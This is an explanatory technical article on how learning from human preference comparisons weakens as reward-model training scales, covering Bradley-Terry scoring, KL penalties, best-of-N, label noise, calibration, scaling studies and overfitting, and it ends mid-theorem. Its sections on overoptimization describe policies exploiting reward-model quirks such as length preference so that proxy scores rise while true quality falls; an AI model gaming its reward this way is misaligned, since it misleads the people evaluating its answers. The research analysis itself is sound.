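# Signal decay in preference-based reward learning as training scales

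## How human comparisons train a model, and what a weaker signal means

Preference-based reward learning trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text, and a model that does this well can continue almost any text, helpfully or not. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer that a computer could maximize, and ideal answers are slow and expensive to write by hand, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these choices, train a second model on them to score any answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

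Signal decay means that models learn less from human comparisons as the datasets, the scoring models and the language models grow. Researchers mostly study it in pieces, under headings such as overfitting, label noise, overoptimization and distribution shift. It is not inevitable. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 15 million pairs drawn from votes on a question-and-answer forum, and the error on some of their tests kept falling as the data grew. Following one comparison from start to finish shows where the signal could weaken.

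### From a choice to a score

An annotator might compare two answers to the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" Answer A explains that green chlorophyll breaks down and reveals yellow pigments that were already in the leaf. Answer B claims that frost dyes the leaf. The annotator picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label recording this choice make a preference pair. The label is a single bit, so it doesn't record how much better A was, or whether the annotator chose it for the chemistry or the tidier prose.

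To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The agreement rate, meaning how often two annotators choose the same answer from a pair, was about 73% among the contractors who labelled the training data.

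The pairs go to a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It reads the prompt with answer A and gives a score, then does the same for answer B. The margin is the first score minus the second, with the chosen answer always first. To connect margins to choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from the 1950s:

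$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator picks A, a margin of 2 means 88%, and a margin of 5 means more than 99%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it, and a raw score of 7 means nothing on its own. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Zhao also treats the formula as a convenience that gives a simple loss, not as a claim that human values come as one number.

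The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$. Suppose that before training the reward model gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.5. The margin is −0.2, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 45%, and the loss is 0.80. Training changes the weights to raise A's score relative to B's. When the margin reaches 2, the loss has fallen to 0.13.

### How much a pair still has to teach

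The slope of the loss with respect to the margin measures how strongly training on one pair pushes that pair's margin up. Its size is $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. This is 0.5 at margin 0, about 0.12 at margin 2, and under 0.01 at margin 5. At margin −2, where the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, it is 0.88.

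The reward model learns almost nothing from a pair it already orders correctly and confidently. This is normal for any classifier with a logistic loss, so gradients that shrink over a training run are not evidence of a fault.

The same arithmetic gives the margin when people disagree. If 100 people judge the leaf answers and 70 choose A, 70 labels push the margin up, each with force $1-\sigma$, and 30 push it down, each with force $\sigma$. These forces balance when $\sigma$ is 0.7, at a margin of about 0.85. More labels in the same proportion would not change this modest margin, which is correct because it reflects real disagreement.

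Some labels that look weak are good labels that produce weak updates. The size of an update depends on the slope multiplied by the gradient of the score difference, and that gradient depends on how differently the reward model represents the two answers internally. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that the updates still grew with the distance between the two representations. Two programs that differ by one fatal bug have similar representations, so they produce a weak update even when the reward model ranks the broken one higher. On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Dividing out the distance raised scores on that category by more than 5%.

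### From a score to a different policy

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. In the standard pipeline it writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no further restriction this would drive the policy towards whatever text scores highest, including text that the reward model scores wrongly. Developers therefore charge a price for movement. The policy maximizes

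$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

where the reference is normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved: for each answer that the policy writes, take the logarithm of how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference, and average. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the price. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers in its training data, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, the reference probability of each answer times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one. In the leaf example, say the reference was equally likely to write A or B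 and the margin is 2. With $\beta=1$ the odds of A over B become 7.4 to 1. With $\beta=10$ they barely move, to 1.2 to 1. The price may buy less than one would hope: in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and brought no measurable gain in quality at a given divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

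Best-of-N selection generates N answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected answers still diverge from the reference because they are not typical of the policy. The conventional formula for this KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10. Each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples, but the method needs no reinforcement learning, and researchers often use it to test reward models.

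Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO gradient contains the same weight, $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, but the margin is computed from the policy's own probabilities.

### Three senses of signal decay

People who say a model no longer learns much from preference labels could mean any of three things. With diminishing returns, each new comparison adds less than the one before. With shrinking margins, the reward model's predictions drift towards 50% while its accuracy barely changes. With misdirection, further training or optimization lowers the true quality of the answers. These can occur separately, and a measurement that detects one can miss another.

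Held-out accuracy is the natural measure of diminishing returns. It is the share of comparisons kept out of training on which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Training on 10,000 pairs, then 20,000, then 40,000 shows how much accuracy each doubling adds. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at a later stage, the best answer quality that optimization could reach. They found that it grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so quality keeps rising with more comparisons, but each doubling adds less.

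A flat accuracy curve is hard to interpret because disagreement among annotators limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose that two annotators from the same pool agree on 73% of pairs, as the InstructGPT contractors did. If every pair is equally hard, each annotator sides with the majority about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73), and a perfect reward model would match about 84% of individual labels. If instead some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, the ceiling is only 73%. A reward model stuck at 72% might therefore have learned nearly all it can from those labels, or it might still be about 12 points below the ceiling.

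#### Shrinking margins

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, deliberately shrank the margins by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs in four public preference datasets. Reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters trained on this data kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing gets 50%, so a model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would score about 55%, only slightly better than guessing. As the noise increased, the predicted probabilities clustered more tightly around 0.5.

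The 70-to-30 example explains most of this. On a pair that everybody would judge the same way, 30% wrong labels lower the best prediction from near certainty to 70%. The margin falls to about 0.85 but stays positive, and accuracy depends only on the margin's sign.

Held-out loss, the same $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ averaged over comparisons outside the training set, does depend on the size of the margins. As an illustration, three imaginary reward models each order 80% of held-out pairs correctly. For simplicity, each model has a single margin size for all its pairs, whether it orders them correctly or not.

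| Size of every margin | Predicted probability | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Gap between prediction and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% | 0.64 | 25 points |
| 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | none |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.01 | 19 points |

These reward models have the same accuracy but different losses. Overconfidence and timidity both raise the loss, and a reward model that predicted 50% for every comparison would have a loss of 0.69, lower than the overconfident model's. So a developer also needs to know whether the predictions are too confident or too timid.

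That is a question about calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean prediction and how often the predicted outcome occurred, with fuller bins given more weight. If the chosen answer always comes first in a preference pair, only a model that always gives the first answer a 100% chance of winning could count as calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that output uncertainty estimates, therefore includes every pair in both orders, with opposite labels, and Shen and colleagues do the same.

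Even then, calibration error can be misleading. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 30% of the labels reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward model trained on clean labels may have been overconfident on the test pairs, and the noise may have happened to correct this. A reward model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has zero calibration error when each pair appears in both orders, even though it can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Calibration error therefore needs to be read alongside held-out loss or a histogram of the predicted probabilities. A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compared reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. It found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but with enough exceptions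 that a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

When a reward model ranks answers correctly, the size of the margins between their scores doesn't matter for best-of-N, which still picks the top answer, but it often matters for reinforcement learning. There, the policy shifts according to the reward divided by $\beta$, so shrinking a margin from 2 to 0.2 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in $\beta$, the penalty on moving away from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that for a simplified policy, a reward model can rank every answer perfectly and still improve the policy arbitrarily slowly because the scores are too close together. Some pipelines reduce this effect. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues used divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt,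 so shrinking all the margins by the same factor would make no difference. Label noise is unlikely to shrink them so evenly, and the division would also enlarge any errors in the scores.

#### Misdirection

In misdirection, the reward model's score may keep rising while the answers get worse. Detecting this requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model, and having humans judge every intermediate policy would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label all the training pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could also score the policies' answers, they could track both scores, and the gold reward first rose and then fell. This is called overoptimization, and it also occurs in DPO. *Scaling Laws for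 Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of curve, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward.

Held-out accuracy can miss all of this because the held-out pairs normally come from the same distribution as the training pairs, and optimization moves the policy away from that distribution. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a quirk that makes the reward model score it far too high. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such answers, which could shift the accuracy by at most 0.2 points, too little to notice. Best-of-1,000 selection would encounter at least one on about 63% of prompts, and would pick one every time it did.

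Accuracy also doesn't reveal errors that the annotators share. If they prefer longer answers, the held-out labels will reflect that preference, and a reward model that has learned to favor length will look accurate. Held-out loss has the same limitation because it relies on the same labels. It is useful for detecting overfitting from training too long on the same comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models tended to overfit after a single pass over the data.

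A gold reward model is correct by definition within an experiment, so it cannot show where human annotators go wrong. Aouad and colleagues, whose gold model had 70 billion parameters, list testing with human preferences as future work. Outside the laboratory, there is no gold model. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their finished policies by measuring how often labellers, including some who had produced none of the training data, preferred the new answers to those of a baseline. This is probably the closest practical substitute, but its reliability depends on the labellers.

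## What more comparisons and larger reward models add

Early estimates came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%.

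A constant gain per doubling means that each new comparison adds less than the one before. The first doubling took 8,000 new comparisons, the last took 32,000, and another would have taken 64,000. If the percentages are points of accuracy, the three doublings of data added about 3 points, while the six or so doublings of model size added about 11. At the same rate, gaining another 10 points from data alone would take about 35 million comparisons.

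The rate probably couldn't have lasted that long anyway, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human, and humans themselves disagreed fairly often. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, and trained reward models of several sizes as the data accumulated. Larger models did better with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. The scaling curve follows Meta's own batches, which total 1,418,091 comparisons. Shen and colleagues cite it as continued improvement at 2.9 million examples, but that total includes public datasets Meta added, with about a million pairs from StackExchange,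 a network of question-and-answer forums.

The curve also reflects changes other than the number of comparisons. Between the first batch and the last, the average example grew from 547 tokens (word fragments) to 1,008, the prompts became harder, and newer versions of the chat model wrote the answers. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, so a reward model trained only on the early batches would be tested partly on kinds of comparisons it had never seen. Some of the later gain may therefore come from training on examples that more closely resemble the later test comparisons.

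Touvron and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward model directly produces a better policy, other things being equal. Other things often aren't equal, as Razin and colleagues show in their proof about perfect rankings with tiny margins.

### When a closer match beats a bigger dataset

Shen and colleagues also varied how much data they used from each of the four public datasets in their label-flipping experiment. The datasets range from 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, records choices between answers from related language models. UltraFeedback's answers and rankings are both synthetic. The LMSYS data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

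On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the training pairs than the smaller models. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. Models needed at least half of the SafeRLHF pairs to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs.

That last measure overstates how well a small sample does, because guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model ends at 70% accuracy, it reaches 95% of its final accuracy at 66.5%, when it still has 3.5 of its 20 points above chance to gain. HH-RLHF probably does contain redundant comparisons, but fewer than the percentages suggest.

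The larger models have learned more before training on any comparisons, so they may order many of the pairs correctly after a few thousand labels. They may also be closer to the maximum accuracy that annotator disagreement allows. Either could explain their smaller gains, even if they learn well from labels. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require repeated labels on the same pairs to estimate that maximum.

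Larger datasets helped much less on RewardBench, where more data often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score. At every sample size, UltraFeedback led on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This mostly reflects how relevant each dataset was to the test. The reward model trained on HH-RLHF learned less of what the test measured, but the result doesn't show that it had stopped learning from the additional pairs.

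Shen and colleagues also tried selecting pairs instead of adding more. They converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs whose two answers were fairly dissimilar. This often helped the 350-million-parameter model, as one might expect from Xie and colleagues' finding that similar answers produce weak updates. For models of a billion parameters or more, a random sample of the same size did about as well.

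### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm

Developers want better answers, which held-out accuracy measures only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues asked how much a given number of comparisons can improve answers, whatever method is used. Gao and colleagues had earlier also varied the size of their preference dataset, but found no clean law for its effect.

The theory starts from a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The base policy picks among relevant responses knowing nothing about their rewards, so on average it gets the mean. An informed policy sees the labels on $M$ comparisons first, and may diverge from the base policy by at most $K$, measured in KL divergence. Its gain over the base policy then satisfies

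$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the proof has one half for each.

The half about $K$ bounds how much reward a policy can gain with a limited amount of movement. Under the base policy, responses with very high reward are rare. To gain anything, the informed policy has to make such responses more likely, which increases the KL divergence. By a standard inequality from information theory, the gain is at most $K/t + ts^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$.

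For best-of-1,000 sampling, the divergence is about 5.9, so the bound is 3.4 standard deviations. This is close to the average for the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve, which is about 3.2.

The other half comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about a response that never appeared in a comparison, so picking it gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every response that did appear could do no better than pick the best of those relevant to the prompt, of which there are at most about $2pM$. The upper tail of a bell curve thins out quickly, so the expected best of that many draws exceeds the mean by at most $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

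This second argument depends only on how many responses the labels cover, not on the labels themselves, so the same upper bound holds for clean and noisy labels.

Aouad and colleagues come close to the upper bound by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair among them. With 5,000 comparisons, that means 100 responses and 4,950 pairs. If the labels are noisy, the share of comparisons that each response wins still gives nearly the right order, because each share averages over 99 comparisons. However, the design covers far fewer than $2M$ responses. As $M$ and $K$ grow, the upper bound exceeds what this method achieves by a factor of at most about 1.41.

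The formula implies that the KL budget should grow roughly with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one relies on the reward model for distinctions that the comparisons cannot support and risks overoptimization.

#### What the formula implies for one more label

Without the constants and $p$, the term that depends on data is $\sqrt{\log M}$. Increasing the number of comparisons a thousandfold, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, doubles the logarithm and so increases this term by about 41%.

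| Comparisons (M) | √(log M) | Added by doubling M | Value of one more comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.129 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.112 | 1/12 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.101 | 1/129 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.092 | 1/1,414 |

One more comparison is worth about 130 times less at 100,000 than at 1,000. Most of that has nothing to do with the square root, since under a plain logarithm the factor would be 100. Measured by doublings the decline is gentle: a doubling at 100,000 is worth about four-fifths of a doubling at 1,000. Over the range that Stiennon and colleagues tested, successive doublings would lose only about 7% of their value in total, which would be hard to notice. (They measured accuracy and the theory concerns answer quality, so the comparison is loose.)

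The numbers depend on ignoring $p$. If only one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons multiplies the full data term by 1.8. Nobody knows what $p$ is for a real language model, and it may not have a definite value. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts.

### Testing the formula with a gold reward model

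Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter language model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, then formed 300 pairs per prompt with no response used twice. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled all the pairs. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-N for many values of N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each reward model reached.

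For the smallest reward model and clean labels, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a plain logarithm for 99.0%, a square root for 80.3% and a straight line for 57.1%. These results rule out the square root and the straight line. The other two curves are very hard to tell apart, and statistical tests found no clear difference between them for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

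This is not surprising, as the two curves barely differ over this range. If both start and end at the same heights, they differ by about 4% of the total rise halfway up. The choice between them matters more for someone planning a larger collection. At 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset, the plain logarithm predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root version predicts 59%.

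With clean labels, the square root fitted better for the larger reward models, at both 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the differences passed the tests. The result was again less clear with noisy labels, which Aouad and colleagues drew at random using the Bradley-Terry model, changing 33.6% of them. The fits still accounted for about 95% or 96% of the variation, but the plain logarithm now fitted slightly better for the smallest model. They suspect that it takes more comparisons to average out the noise before the predicted shape appears clearly. They did not run the 4-billion-parameter model on noisy labels.

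They also replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, as the ideal policy under a KL penalty would. The results hardly changed. However, both versions used a fixed pool of samples instead of training the policy, so unlike reinforcement learning, they couldn't move toward responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

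A larger worry is that the experiment supports the shape of the curve much better than it supports the theory's explanation for it. In the proof, a response that never appeared in a comparison offers no gain. None of the experiment's test prompts appeared in training, so the theory, read literally, predicts no improvement. The reward models did improve the answers, because they learn what good answers have in common and can apply it to new prompts. The theory could account for this if each "response" were treated as a type of answer that recurs across prompts, but then $2M$ would no longer be a count of anything observable.

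The dataset grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered all 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels. A developer who collected more labels on the same prompts could see the gains shrink faster.

The search for the best N stopped at 8,192, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8, while $\log M$ reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset. If the best N for the largest datasets was above 8,192, the experiment underestimates how much the last comparisons helped.

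Although the experiment can show diminishing returns, its labels come from a gold reward model, so it cannot test whether more human labels would move a policy further from the intended behavior.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Wang and colleagues used real human judgements and fifty times as many pairs. On StackExchange, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can accept one answer, which the researchers counted as an extra vote. Two answers to the same question form a preference pair if their totals differ. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on 12 test sets unrelated to the forum.

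The adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a planted factual error, miss part of the question or wander off topic. The loss on these tests fell as a power law for all three model sizes, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by a similar proportion. Each added pair still helps less than the one before, but the loss shows no sign of levelling off.

The six objective tests have correct answers and cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. On these tests, whether more data helped depended on the model's size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion model improved a little on two and got worse on others, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six.

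This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that larger models gained less from more data. The difference is probably due to the tests. Shen and colleagues tested for the preferences in the training set, which a capable model learns quickly and cannot predict more accurately than their noise allows. Recognizing a correct proof or a working program is a different task, and a small model may be unable to do it, in which case more votes on other people's proofs will not help.

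On the subjective tests, more data did not help at any model size. These tests record which answers were preferred by visitors to Chatbot Arena, the trained annotators behind the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4 following guidelines. The loss levelled off early or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model.

Near the end of training, at about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly while its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model finding a more general representation of preferences. They may be right, but they report it for a single run, and an unusual ordering of the data could produce a similar pattern.

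### Does style explain the flat curves?

Wang and colleagues suspect that style causes much of the flatness. As training went on, their reward models gave less weight to length and formatting. If the people or models labelling a test favour long, well-formatted answers, a reward model that has stopped rewarding these will do worse on that test, even if it has become better at judging content.

The part about training is well supported. At the start, the reward model relied on length even more than the voters did. Very early in training, it was already 82% accurate on held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% accurate on those in which the shorter answer had won. The first figure then stayed roughly constant, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. So the later training pairs mostly improved the model's accuracy where relying on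 length gave the wrong answer, which an average over all pairs would not have shown.

To test the effect of style on the subjective scores, Wang and colleagues predicted each test label from the reward model's margin and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. Controlling for style in this way gives a fairer measure of the margin's contribution. It changed the results considerably for Chatbot Arena and for GPT-4's labels, and the change grew with training. The 72-billion-parameter model now scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

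But controlling for style did not make the loss fall with more data, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question. HelpSteer2 is the hardest case for their explanation. Adjusting for style barely changed its labels, yet the loss still did not fall with more data, so a preference for length or bold text does not explain the flat curve.

Another possible explanation is overconfidence, which can raise the loss while accuracy stays the same. It is probably not the full explanation, because the style analysis rescales the margins to fit the test labels, even in the version without style terms, and there was still no improvement with more data.

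Disagreement among the labellers could explain a curve that levels off, but not one that rises. Forum users and chatbot users may also differ in preferences that counting headings would not reveal. Wang and colleagues mention emotional and cultural preferences that they could not measure.

In their best-of-N experiment, the apparent benefit of more training pairs depended heavily on the judge. They generated 256 answers per prompt, let successive versions of the reward model pick the best, and had an AI judge compare the picks on two public benchmarks. The 72-billion-parameter model's picks were best on Alpaca Eval after 0.6 million training pairs, but on Arena Hard they kept improving until 10 million. Over the same period, the chosen answers became shorter. The judge is told to value concise answers on Arena Hard, but only to choose the best output on Alpaca Eval. A developer who had looked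 only at Alpaca Eval would have concluded that more than 14 million of the 15 million pairs were useless or harmful.

### From forum votes to paid annotation

The forum experiment shows that a large reward model can keep learning useful things from noisy human judgements as the dataset grows well beyond the size of Meta's. It is weaker evidence of how training on 15 million paid comparisons would turn out.

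A net vote total pools the opinions of several readers who chose to read the question and may know the subject, whereas a paid comparison often comes from one person who follows written guidelines and has to judge whatever pair appears. People wrote most of the forum answers for other people, and the fifteen million old forum pairs don't change as the policy improves. Paid comparisons usually concern the policy's own answers, so later batches contain different and often closer pairs.

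The choice of forum also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 800,000 pairs scored 84.4% on RewardBench when the pairs came from StackExchange, 77.0% when they came from Reddit and 69.0% when they came from Quora. Wang and colleagues used StackExchange for the scaling curves because it did best in this trial. The curve for Reddit might have flattened much sooner.

Pairs of forum answers that differed by only one or two votes were about as useful overall as pairs that differed by more than ten, although scores on individual benchmarks moved by up to 5 points. This would be surprising for paid labels, where a slight preference usually goes with less agreement and lower accuracy. The final helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* was 80.7% accurate on pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator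 was unsure. On a forum, the vote gap may be small because few people read the answers, rather than because the answers were close in quality.

To test more directly whether votes can replace annotation, Wang and colleagues took the reward models trained on forum votes and trained them further on ordinary preference datasets. With the 7,000 pairs of HelpSteer2, the forum training raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices from 64.8% to 66.7%, after controlling for style. With a dataset of 800,000 pairs, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.9%. So the model did learn something about subjective preferences from the votes, even though the forum-trained model alone had shown no trend on them, and the votes helped more when other comparisons were scarce. But the votes did not fully replace annotation, since training on 15 million votes and then 7,000 pairs still gave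 lower accuracy than training on 800,000 pairs with no votes.

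## How reward models overfit their training comparisons

Wang and colleagues had enough forum votes that they never had to reuse a pair. Developers who pay for comparisons have far fewer, and they could get more training out of them by making several passes, called epochs, through the dataset. A reward model is overfitting if the extra epochs improve its predictions on the training pairs but worsen its predictions on new ones.

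### One pass or several

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the reward model for more than one epoch quickly worsened its loss on held-out comparisons, but changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) by up to half had little effect.

A reward model can overfit within a single epoch. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in one pass and overfitted. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step, which gave much better accuracy and loss on held-out data.

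Many recent recipes still use one pass, including those in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) explains this choice by the small size of preference datasets relative to the model's capacity. *RLBFF* (2025) limits Bradley-Terry models to one epoch because they are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", but allows three for generative reward models, which output their judgments as text. Small datasets can also lead developers to make more passes. The recipe in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes three passes through about 1,000 comparisons and keeps the version with the lowest loss on 113 held-out comparisons.

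Most of these recipes take the one-pass rule from earlier work, but experiments that varied the number of epochs give more mixed evidence. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate analysis they trained for five epochs, and accuracy still didn't fall significantly. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs. They selected the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of these were trained for two epochs. Several of the reward models that worked well in reinforcement learning were also trained for more than one epoch.

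The 18 winners show that a second epoch isn't always harmful. Their results can't show how much the second epoch contributed, because the search that produced them also varied the learning rate and the random seed.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the use of different metrics. Ouyang and colleagues saw the deterioration in the loss, while the other two groups looked at accuracy, which can hold steady when overconfidence raises the loss. How much an epoch changes the weights also depends on the learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues used $9\times10^{-6}$, whereas *RLBFF* searched between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$. Other things being equal, one pass at the higher rate changes the weights at least as much as three at any of the lower rates.

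### When one label decides a margin

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, tried to explain the overfitting with an example small enough to solve by hand. One prompt has three possible answers. Answer 1 has a true reward of 1, and answers 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer answer 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons between answers 1 and 2, and one between answers 1 and 3. The reward model is a list of three scores, which can take any value.

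The thousand comparisons determine the margin between options 1 and 2 quite precisely. About 731 of the labels favor option 1, so the opposing pulls from the two sets of labels balance at a margin of about 1. Chance will rarely shift this margin by more than 0.15.

Only one label affects the margin between options 1 and 3. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the direction of that label and would reach zero only at infinity. The best-fitting margin is therefore plus infinity if the label favors option 1 and minus infinity if it favors option 3, which happens with probability 0.27. In that case, option 3 has the highest score of the three, and a policy that maximizes the score without a KL penalty will always choose it and earn a true reward of 0.

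Stopping early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all the scores start equal, one gradient step on the whole dataset moves each score in proportion to that option's wins minus its losses. In a typical sample, option 1 has 462 more wins than losses, option 2 has 462 more losses than wins, and option 3's wins and losses differ by one. Option 1 therefore ends up far ahead, even when the label on option 3's only comparison is wrong.

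After one step, the scores put option 3 halfway between options 1 and 2, when it is really no better than option 2. Further training would correct the margin between options 1 and 2, but would also push the margin between options 1 and 3 towards infinity. After many steps, though, this second margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

#### Unbounded loss with any amount of data

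The theorem behind the example concerns the expected loss on new comparisons, $L$. Take any dataset size $n$ above 500. There is a problem with three options in which, with a probability of at least 0.09, the fully fitted scores $\hat r$ do worse than the true rewards $r^*$ by any amount one cares to name:

$$L(\hat r) - L(r^*) \ge C \quad \text{for arbitrarily large } C$$

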